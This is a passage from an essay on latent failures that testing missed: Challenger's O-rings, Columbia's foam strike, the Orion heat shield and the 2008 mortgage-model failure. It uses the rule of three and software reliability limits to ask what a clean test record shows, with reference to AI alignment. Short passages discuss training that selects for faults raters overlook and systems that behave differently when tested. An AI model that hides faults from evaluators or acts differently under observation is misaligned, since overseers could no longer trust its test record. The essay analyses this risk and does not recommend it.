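# Hidden failures that testing missed in safety-critical fields, and what they imply for AI alignment

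## Latent failures and what a clean test record can show

A latent failure is a system flaw that causes no visible harm until particular conditions arise. The system can pass its tests and work for years before then. Spacecraft, medicines, mortgage securities, industrial chemicals and software have all failed in this way, some after decades of good service. People who work on AI safety cite these histories when they argue about whether an AI system that behaves well in testing will keep doing so afterwards.

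The idea of latent failures comes from accident research. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished two ways in which people cause disasters. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect. Front-line workers such as pilots, ships' crews and control-room staff usually commit them. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with what Reason calls local triggering factors. Designers, managers and regulators commit most of these, long before the accident and far from where it happens.

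The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, had both active and latent failures. The active failure was that the crew left harbour with the bow doors open. The latent failures were overwork, undermanning and strong pressure from management to keep to a tight schedule. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had also left the ship trimmed nose-down that day. In Reason's view, each cause of such an accident is necessary but not sufficient. He also cited an analysis of 180 nuclear industry event reports from 1983 and 1984. It identified 387 root causes, of which only about 8% began with the operators.

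Reason's latent failures are all human decisions or actions. The term is just as useful for a fault in a line of code or a side effect that no chemist has looked for, and in this wider sense it covers any dormant flaw, whatever its source. A trigger is the change in conditions that turns a latent failure into an actual one. A clean record is a run of tests or uses in which nobody saw the failure in question. Operating conditions are the range of situations a system meets in real use, as opposed to those sampled in tests.

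Reason thought it virtually impossible to foresee everything that could trigger a latent failure, but he thought people with enough access to a system and enough knowledge of it could assess its flaws before a trigger arrived. He recognised that the concept would be of little use if investigators could identify latent failures only in hindsight, after a particular accident, and in 1990 he called its terms "still unacceptably vague". In *Human error* (2000), a short essay for doctors, he wrote without that reservation that latent conditions can be identified and remedied before anything goes wrong. The essay offers well-run aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres as models, but gives no count of flaws found this way.

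### Iterative design and problems nobody sees

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, in all the conditions it will meet. The ordinary approach would be iterative design, which means building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and repeating. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth grants that this method works well in most technical fields. If it works for alignment too, he reasons, people will see the problems and fix them, and humanity probably survives. He concludes that the futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones in which iterative design fails, so anyone who wants to make them less likely should work on the ways it can fail. His argument includes no estimate of how likely such failures are, and there are objections to it, but the failures he describes are specific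 enough to compare with real cases.

Sometimes people's incentives lead them to hide a problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers for every reduction in the error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, the software fails silently, and the customers are no better off. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce the kinds of output people rate highly, has the same structure. It removes some faults but also selects for those the raters overlook. This is an argument from incentives, and Wentworth has not measured how many faults the method hides compared with how many it removes.

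At other times nobody knows what to look for. Suppose someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether the design converts easily into a bomb. No amount of testing it as a generator would answer that question. It is not obvious that a second AI could help by suggesting better questions. In Wentworth's example, a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder could hear an accurate warning and have no easy way to tell it from a false one. He would need to know a great deal of chemistry or experiment with homemade explosives.

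Feedback can also take decades, as it did with leaded gasoline, where no laboratory test of reasonable length would have shown the harm. Wentworth adds a difficulty he thinks is peculiar to alignment. Working out what to want is a large part of the problem, while people in most fields already know what they want and are trying to get it.

While any of these kinds of break lasts, the people running the loop see a clean record and so find nothing to fix. Statisticians have worked out fairly exactly how much those people can conclude from such a record, at least for the simplest case.

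### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability *p*, independently of every other use. It gets through one use with probability 1 − *p* and through *n* uses with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now suppose that *n* tests have all come back clean. If *p* is tiny, that is no surprise; if *p* is large, it would take extraordinary luck. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at 5%, so the thing to find is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

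(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* independent trials with no failure is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues brought the rule to surgeons' attention in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when surgeons had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths and sometimes no complications. They credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician J. A. Hanley. The approximation is good above about 30 trials and not bad below that (at 20 trials it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%). When they applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, the upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending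 on the size of the series.

If a product passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures, and the clean test record is compatible with that. A million clean tests would lower the figure to 3,000. Lowering it to one would take three billion clean tests, three times the number of uses.

The limit is the highest rate consistent with the data at that level of confidence, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. It applies to the group as a whole, and the limit for a subgroup can be much higher. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups by age and sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 300 of the 10,000 subjects in a trial are over eighty, a clean trial shows only that the risk for people of that age is below about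 1 in 100.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries require failure rates far below anything in these examples. The best-known figure comes from civil aviation, where regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of a type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, shows how to derive the figure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If a hundred different faults could each destroy an aircraft, each fault can be allowed to occur about once in a billion hours.

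One copy of a system with exactly this failure rate would run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, on average before it failed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated the testing time for a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Testing would take 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,155 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. They note that the cost of such systems rarely allows testing more than ten copies. Even these times are too short, because they allow for observing only one failure, which is poor evidence of a rate. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure.

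Butler and Finelli rule out two ways around this. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. But bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and those that cause rare ones show up late. For five of the six programs they examined, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take more than 100,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But a shared cause can make parts fail at the same moment, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and programmers who solve the same hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more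 coincident errors than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system whose true rate of joint failure is one in ten million hours. A tester could run it for a hundred years, most likely see no joint failure, and believe it a thousand times safer than it is.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, writing in the same year, put the matter in terms of belief. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagine an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate, to whom every rate seems equally plausible. The program then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the observer should now give it a probability of

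*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of surviving another *t* hours. Put *t* equal to *t*₀ and the answer is one half. After a thousand clean hours there is an even chance of a thousand more, and about one chance in a thousand of a million more. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours must first watch a billion hours go by.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that such perfect ignorance is rather unrealistic, since engineers know things about a system before they test it. They ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, from a thousand failure-free hours, that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In their first example, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance, so the test raised their confidence by only four percentage points.

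Confidence in a new product might still come from a good record with the same methods, but this evidence is also weak. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and the observer began with no view of its reliability, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short, assuming it resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that assumption is likely to be false.

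Very reliable systems can exist, but by these arguments no feasible amount of testing can establish their reliability in advance. Telephone switches in the American Bell system were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. Rushby puts the practical limit of testing at a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini object that they never set a fixed number and that applying one to every system would be absurd. Cheap computing has made enormous simulated test campaigns feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini say the doubt then moves to whether the simulation and the means of judging its results can be trusted.

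### Whether the tests resemble the use

All the arithmetic so far assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the operating conditions. Rushby's strict version of this assumption requires each kind of test case to occur with exactly the probability it has in real operation. He explains that this matters so much for software because software does not wear out. A software fault always causes a failure when the circumstances that activate it occur, so the only element of chance is whether they occur. The *p* in the rule of three therefore describes a system together with a set of conditions. If the conditions change, there is a new *p*, and the old tests may provide very little evidence about it.

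If 1% of the real uses of the product with 10,000 clean tests are of a kind that the testers never tried, the tests put no limit on the failure rate within that 1%. If the product always fails there, a billion uses will produce ten million failures, more than thirty times the upper limit of 300,000 given by the rule of three. Running a billion more tests of the old kind would not reduce that number.

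Builders of physical things have a partial remedy. They can test a beam under more weight than it will ever carry, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold five. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this inference depends on continuity and on knowing which stresses matter, and that both are usually missing for software. Software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. The rule of three also does not account for a subject that behaves differently because it is being tested.

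Four questions are worth asking about any failure that testing missed: what people tested and under what conditions; what the clean record was and how high a failure rate it left open; what changed between the tests and the disaster; and who had seen a sign beforehand. On the last question, Reason borrows from the sociologist Ron Westrum a list of what organisations do with unwelcome observations. Some punish the observer, some keep the observer on but dispute the observation, and some fix the one faulty item while denying any wider problem. If somebody had noticed a sign, an account of the failure needs to explain how the organisation treated the report; otherwise, only better tests or more knowledge could have helped.

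## The shuttles Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had brought their crews home, but by the rule of three, that record is consistent with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Engineers had been finding damage in joints of that kind since the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

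### How the joint sealed

Two solid-fuel boosters provided most of the shuttle's thrust for the first two minutes of flight. Thiokol, a company in Utah, built them for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of four steel cases full of fuel. Crews put the stack together at the launch site, so engineers called the joints between the cases field joints. At each one, the rim of one case (the tang) slotted into a U-shaped channel in the next (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings ran around the joint, one behind the other, and a layer of putty kept the flame off them.

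The joint relied on the pressure of ignition to seal it. Thiokol expected hot gas to push the putty inwards and squeeze the air in front of it. The air would then force the primary O-ring into the gap between tang and clevis, closing it within a fraction of a second. If the primary ring failed, the pressure would do the same to the secondary ring behind it. In 1977 Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The tang and clevis bent apart by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch, although the designers had expected them to bend together. The rings therefore had to spring back fast enough to follow a widening gap.

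Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems, but Marshall's did. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. The next year he drafted a memo calling a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". NASA kept the design but tightened the joint with larger O-rings and thicker shims. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

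When engineers took recovered boosters apart, they found two kinds of damage. Erosion was rubber lost where hot gas had struck an O-ring, often through a small hole in the putty that focused the gas into a jet. Blow-by was gas that had got past a ring before it sealed, leaving soot in the grease behind it. When both happened together, the ring burned away while it was still moving into place. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described this as a race between the erosion and the seal. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

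The ground tests gave little reason to worry about the O-rings, which were undamaged in all seven motors that Thiokol fired before the first launch, including the coldest test, at 40°F. But Thiokol fired the motors horizontally, while flight boosters stood upright, and technicians apparently smoothed out holes in the putty beforehand. In flight, such holes focused jets of hot gas on the O-rings.

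### How damage became acceptable

The second shuttle flight came back with a primary ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches, the worst erosion ever found on a recovered field joint. Nobody raised it at the readiness review for the next launch. After two more rings eroded in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches and found in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held pressure. NASA approved the next flight on this margin of about 5%. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, told the commission that this was about two and a half times the worst erosion on a field joint.

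In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to treating such figures as a safety factor. A bridge built to hold three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. If an ordinary load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. Likewise, the O-rings were not supposed to erode. The formula that predicted the erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some points were twice the predicted value. Feynman compared the argument from past flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot does little to show that the next is safe.

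Erosion exceeded the calculated maximum on a flight in April 1985, when a primary ring in a nozzle joint, lower down the booster, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The gas went on to erode the secondary ring. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal flag on a problem that NASA had to resolve or explain before flying again. He then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last. He said the leak check before launch had been too weak, so the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, and that raising the pressure of the check would solve this. But a stronger check also blew more holes in the putty. Nozzle joints had shown damage on 12% of flights when the check used 50 pounds per square inch, on 56% at 100 pounds and on 88% at 200. Thiokol and Marshall knew about the holes and kept the higher pressure.

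By then, some engineers no longer believed the reassurances. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the same failure in a field joint could kill a crew. In October Robert Ebeling, who managed the final assembly of the motors, began a report on the team trying to fix the seals with the word "HELP!" In between, Thiokol and Marshall managers had briefed NASA headquarters on the full history of the erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a solution. The Rogers Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

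### The eve of the launch

The coldest launch before *Challenger*'s had taken place a year earlier, with the joints at 53°F, and it had produced the worst blow-by. Thiokol then compressed O-rings between metal plates and drew the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. In flight, the rings had less than a second to seal. In the test at 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

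On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Ebeling heard that the temperature at the Florida launch site could fall to 18°F overnight, and he called the Thiokol engineers together. At 8:45 that evening they began a telephone conference with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center, presenting some 14 charts, a few of them handwritten. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would be harder and slower to move, like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, concluded that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

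NASA's managers challenged the evidence. Someone on the line pointed out that a flight at 75°F the previous October had also had blow-by. Boisjoly answered that the soot on the colder flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that under it NASA might not be able to fly until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation, though he would not launch against it. The managers had some evidence of their own from two laboratory tests at 30°F, in which an O-ring had sealed under ignition pressure, although the tests used a scaled device and not a real joint.

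Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their objections again, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said the company had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

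Lund later told the Rogers Commission that in all his earlier dealings with Marshall, Thiokol had needed to show that it was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at about 11:30 to warn him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings. He considered that question settled at his own level, since nobody had broken any launch criteria.

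In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used details like this one to explain the accident through what she called the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known anomaly because it has not yet caused disaster. She concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, contrary to the common view that they had knowingly broken them under pressure. Each time the damage exceeded expectations, engineers analysed it, ran tests, documented a reason to accept it and took that reason through the formal review. Each time, they came to consider slightly more damage normal. Even waivers were a routine procedure at NASA, with their own signatures.

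The commission's evidence supports much of this. It found that the launch preparations had followed the prescribed steps "in a procedural sense". But it also found that Marshall had broken NASA's rules by not reporting this launch constraint to the programme managers at the next level up. Five days before the launch, Marshall staff recorded the O-ring problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. As *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises it, the commission's view was harsher than Vaughan's. It held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to prevent a predictable accident.

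### The flights missing from the plot

The participants in the telephone conference looked at the seven flights on which heat had damaged a field joint, but did not compare them with the undamaged flights. The joint temperatures on those flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Damage had occurred at both ends of that range and in the middle, so temperature did not seem to matter.

NASA also had sixteen flights with undamaged field joints, all launched at 66°F or above. When those flights are included, all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer ones. (The Rogers Commission counts twenty warmer flights, but the boosters from one sank, leaving data from 23 of the 24 flights.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. That slightly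 overstates the evidence, because the 63°F cutoff was chosen after seeing the data. Air temperatures show a similar pattern. According to the commission's findings, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), damage occurred on four of the 21 launches in air at 61°F or warmer and on every colder launch.

All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure for field joints to 200 pounds, so the leak check might also explain the pattern. But among the fifteen flights that used the higher pressure throughout, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the eleven warm ones did, so the effect of temperature is still there in the smaller sample. The University of Waterloo has used the case to teach statistics students the risk of judging a trend from only part of the data.

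Three years after the accident, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis that somebody could have run that night. Their *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the chance of heat damage to the primary ring of any one field joint, and *t* is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their fitted equation is

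ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

The odds of damage roughly triple for every ten degrees of cooling. The equation gives a 14% chance of damage to each joint at 60°F and 26% at 53°F. At 31°F, the joint temperature at *Challenger*'s launch, it gives 82%, which implies damage to about five of the shuttle's six field joints.

Damage to the primary ring led to disaster only if gas also got past it, eroded the secondary ring and broke through that. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the probability of each further step, from much less data, and combined these estimates. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F at no less than 13%. Waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced their minimum estimate to 2%.

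The figure for 31°F is a long extrapolation, because that temperature is 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch and all the earlier launches fell within a range of 28 degrees. The estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape at temperatures no shuttle had flown in, so the real risk could have been much higher or lower. Lund's original recommendation did not depend on this assumption, because the flights between 53°F and 81°F were enough to show that the risk rose as the temperature fell. That was a good reason not to launch in colder weather.

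### One loss in a hundred flights

Feynman also asked people at NASA how likely the shuttle was to fail and kill its crew. Working engineers estimated about 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature rockets might do better, perhaps 1 in 50, and that with special care the rate might fall below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, so the risk from them was twice the rate for one.

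NASA officials replied that Ullian's count came from unmanned rockets, and that for crewed flight the agency relied on engineering judgment, not numerical probability. NASA had distrusted such numbers for some time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Feynman asked why, if judgment was to replace statistics, the managers' judgment differed so enormously from their engineers'.

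The shuttles flew 135 times before NASA retired them in 2011, and two were lost, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Two accidents are too few to fix the rate precisely, and a 95% interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. That range includes the engineers' estimate and several others, but the managers' figure is far below it.

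Feynman suspected that the weakness went beyond the boosters, so he looked at the shuttle's main engines. The original certification rule required two sample engines to each run for twice the certified time without failure. Later, when engineers found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds. The managers argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. The blades played no part in either accident, but Feynman saw the same slow loosening of standards in NASA's treatment of them as in its treatment of the O-rings.

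### Columbia

NASA redesigned the field joint, and the next 87 shuttle flights returned safely. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off, a piece of insulating foam the size of a suitcase broke away from the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and *Columbia* broke up over Texas, killing its crew of seven.

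That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had been falling off the tank since the first flight, in 1981, although NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could harm the shuttle. After that first flight, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable photographs. The bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where a strut joined the tank, had shed pieces on roughly one flight in ten. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 marks in their tiles. Since technicians could always repair the damage, NASA gradually stopped treating foam strikes as a threat to the flight and classed them as a maintenance matter.

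In October 2002 a piece of the bipod ramp hit one of the boosters and dented a metal ring. Managers chose not to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required them to resolve it before flying again. They ordered a study due after the next two launches, the second of which was *Columbia*'s last flight.

After *Challenger*, NASA gave the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell the chance to study parts of the shuttle. She chose the tiles because astronauts and the head of mission safety told her they were worried about them. She describes the project in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The part that failed in 2003, however, was the front edge of the wing, where the foam hit panels made of reinforced carbon, a stronger material than the tiles.

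Engineers saw the strike on film the day after the launch and began to estimate the damage. They used Crater, a formula derived from test impacts, for the tiles, but the piece of foam was several hundred times larger than the largest test projectile. Crater predicted that the foam would go through the tile. The engineers discounted the result because the formula usually overestimated damage for the small impacts it was designed for, and because it ignored a denser layer at the base of each tile. They used a formula based on ice impacts for the carbon panels, and reasoned that foam would do less harm because it was lighter.

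Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but nobody in charge approved a request. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, cancelled one when she could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the images. The board found that the engineers had been expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove that it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal in 1986, and the astronaut Sally Ride, who sat on both inquiries, noticed the resemblance. At the board's request, NASA worked out that if it had learned of the hole early in the flight, it could possibly have sent another shuttle, *Atlantis*, to fetch the crew. The rescue would have been risky but feasible.

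Even after the accident, many at NASA doubted that foam could have broken a carbon panel. In July 2003, investigators at a laboratory in Texas used a gas gun to fire a 1.67-pound block of foam at a real panel at about 775 feet per second. It knocked a hole about 16 inches across. NASA had flown the shuttle for 22 years without testing a panel against a piece of foam that size.

The *Columbia* board adopted Vaughan's idea of normalized deviance and recommended that NASA set up a technical authority independent of the programme's schedule and budget, citing the Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as a model. A plot of the O-ring flights would have shown *Challenger*'s managers that cold was dangerous, but the foam record contained no comparable trend, only strikes of varying size that the shuttle had survived. *Columbia*'s managers lacked a test of the wing or a photograph of it.

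### The Orion heat shield

NASA met a similar problem with its next crewed spacecraft, the Orion capsule, which it built to take astronauts to the Moon. Orion's heat shield is 16.5 feet across and made of blocks of Avcoat, a material with silica fibres that dates from the Apollo programme. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, the surface should blacken and gently char away during re-entry. After Orion returned from its first trip round the Moon, the uncrewed Artemis I mission, in December 2022, NASA engineers found that the material had worn away differently than they had predicted, with pieces of char breaking off at more than 100 places. The capsule still landed safely, and instruments showed that a crew would have been comfortable.

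NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, also lists unexpected melting in the bolts that hold the capsule to its service module. At the time, engineers were considering whether to change the shield or the capsule's path through the atmosphere. In December 2024 NASA announced that gas had formed inside the Avcoat during the descent and, unable to escape, had cracked the outer layer. NASA had reproduced the cracking in ground tests. It kept the same type of shield for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, and changed the descent to shorten the phase in which the gas had built up.

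Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher who had flown on the first shuttle mission after *Columbia*, was the best-known critic of this decision. He argued that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it and was again justifying a launch with a part it knew to be defective. NASA's defenders could answer that the agency had spent two years looking for the cause and had changed the flight because of what it found, rather than treating the safe landing of Artemis I as proof that the shield was sound. Nobody did that for the O-rings or the foam. But the dispute was over whether the explanation was complete, and even a thorough search may find only part of a cause.

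Artemis II splashed down on 10 April 2026. Some people saw a white patch on the capsule in early photographs and claimed online that the heat shield had failed. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, rejected the claims, and Scripps News' *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online* reports the agency's explanation that the patch matched its test results. After a first inspection, NASA said the shield had "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified", according to Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2’s Heat Shield Hold Up?*.

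A single good landing is weak evidence about the failure rate, since a shield that failed on half its flights would still have an even chance of passing. The match between the shield's predicted and actual condition is better evidence, because if the explanation had been wrong, new damage could easily have appeared. Photographs of the surface cannot rule out cracks underneath. FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?* reports that NASA planned to send the shield to Marshall over the summer, where engineers would cut samples from it and X-ray its interior.

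## Mortgage securities and bank risk models before 2008

Unlike NASA's managers, who distrusted numerical estimates of risk, banks and credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely they are to pay, built a market on them. In 2006 alone Moody's, one of the three large agencies, gave its top grade of AAA to 9,029 securities backed by American home loans, worth $869 billion. Agencies later downgraded 83% of them. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes these figures from a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash. At the time of the hearing, only four American companies had the same grade.

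The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) described the collapse of the housing bubble as the spark for the crisis. The collapse exposed a flaw in how banks and rating agencies calculated the chance that many borrowers would stop paying at once.

### Making safe bonds out of risky loans

A bank turns mortgages into bonds by pooling thousands of the loans and selling investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims come in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche bears the first losses, and a higher one loses money only after losses have wiped out every tranche below it. Investors in the top tranches accept less interest in return for this protection.

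*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) starts with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of defaulting and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and issues two claims of $1. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, and the senior claim fails only if both default. If defaults are independent, the junior claim fails 19% of the time and the senior claim fails 1% of the time. The bank can then pair the junior claim with one from another pool and divide the pair in the same way. The new senior claim fails 3.6% of the time, so it is safer than the original bonds even though it is built from the riskier claims. But if the two bonds in a pool always default together, the first senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond.

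Investors were slow to buy the lower tranches of mortgage pools, which rating agencies graded around BBB. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, bankers therefore bought these tranches, pooled them and divided the pool into new tranches. They called the result a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and the agencies graded most of it AAA. One banker told a conference that bankers had "created the investor" for the lower tranches.

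Earlier CDOs had held a wider mixture of assets, including loans on mobile homes and leases on aircraft, and some of these had gone bad. Many in the industry blamed the variety, since no manager could be an expert in everything. They turned to mortgages, which seemed to have a good record. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) reports that 70% of the securities in an average CDO of this kind were backed directly by housing loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing. About three-quarters of the CDOs consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006.

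### One shared factor

To grade a tranche, an agency needed the probability that a given number of loans would default together. The standard tool was a family of models called the Gaussian copula. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. The Gaussian version gives them the same dependence as variables in a joint normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several variables.

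The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears (2014) traced the history of the Gaussian copula through 114 interviews with people in the market. According to their paper, *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, Oldrich Vasicek developed the first version between 1987 and 1991 to value pools of company loans. He saw at once that defaults could not be independent, because all firms depend on the same economy. He had almost no data on how strongly defaults were correlated, so he used the most familiar mathematics. David Li later extended the approach with copulas, which actuaries had used to study how the death of a husband or wife affects the survivor.

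In the simplest version, each loan has a hidden score, √ρ·*M* + √(1 − ρ)·*Z*. *M* is a factor common to every loan, usually interpreted as the state of the economy. *Z* is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two loans. A loan defaults if its score falls below a cut-off, which the modeller sets so that the overall chance of default is *p*. Once *M* is known, the chance that any one loan defaults is

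Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ·*M*) / √(1 − ρ)]

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of defaulting within ten years, and a tranche loses money once 20 have defaulted. If the defaults are independent, the tranche's chance of a loss is about one in ten million. If ρ is 0.3, the share of loans that default depends on the economy: 2.5% in an average economy, with *M* at 0, 26% with *M* at −2, and 50% with *M* at −3. Defaults reach 20% when *M* falls to about −1.72, and a bell-curve variable falls that low 4.3% of the time. The 4.3% is exact for a very large pool and close for 100 loans. If *p*, each loan's chance of default, is really 10%, an *M* of −1.05 is enough, and the chance of a loss rises to 14.6%.

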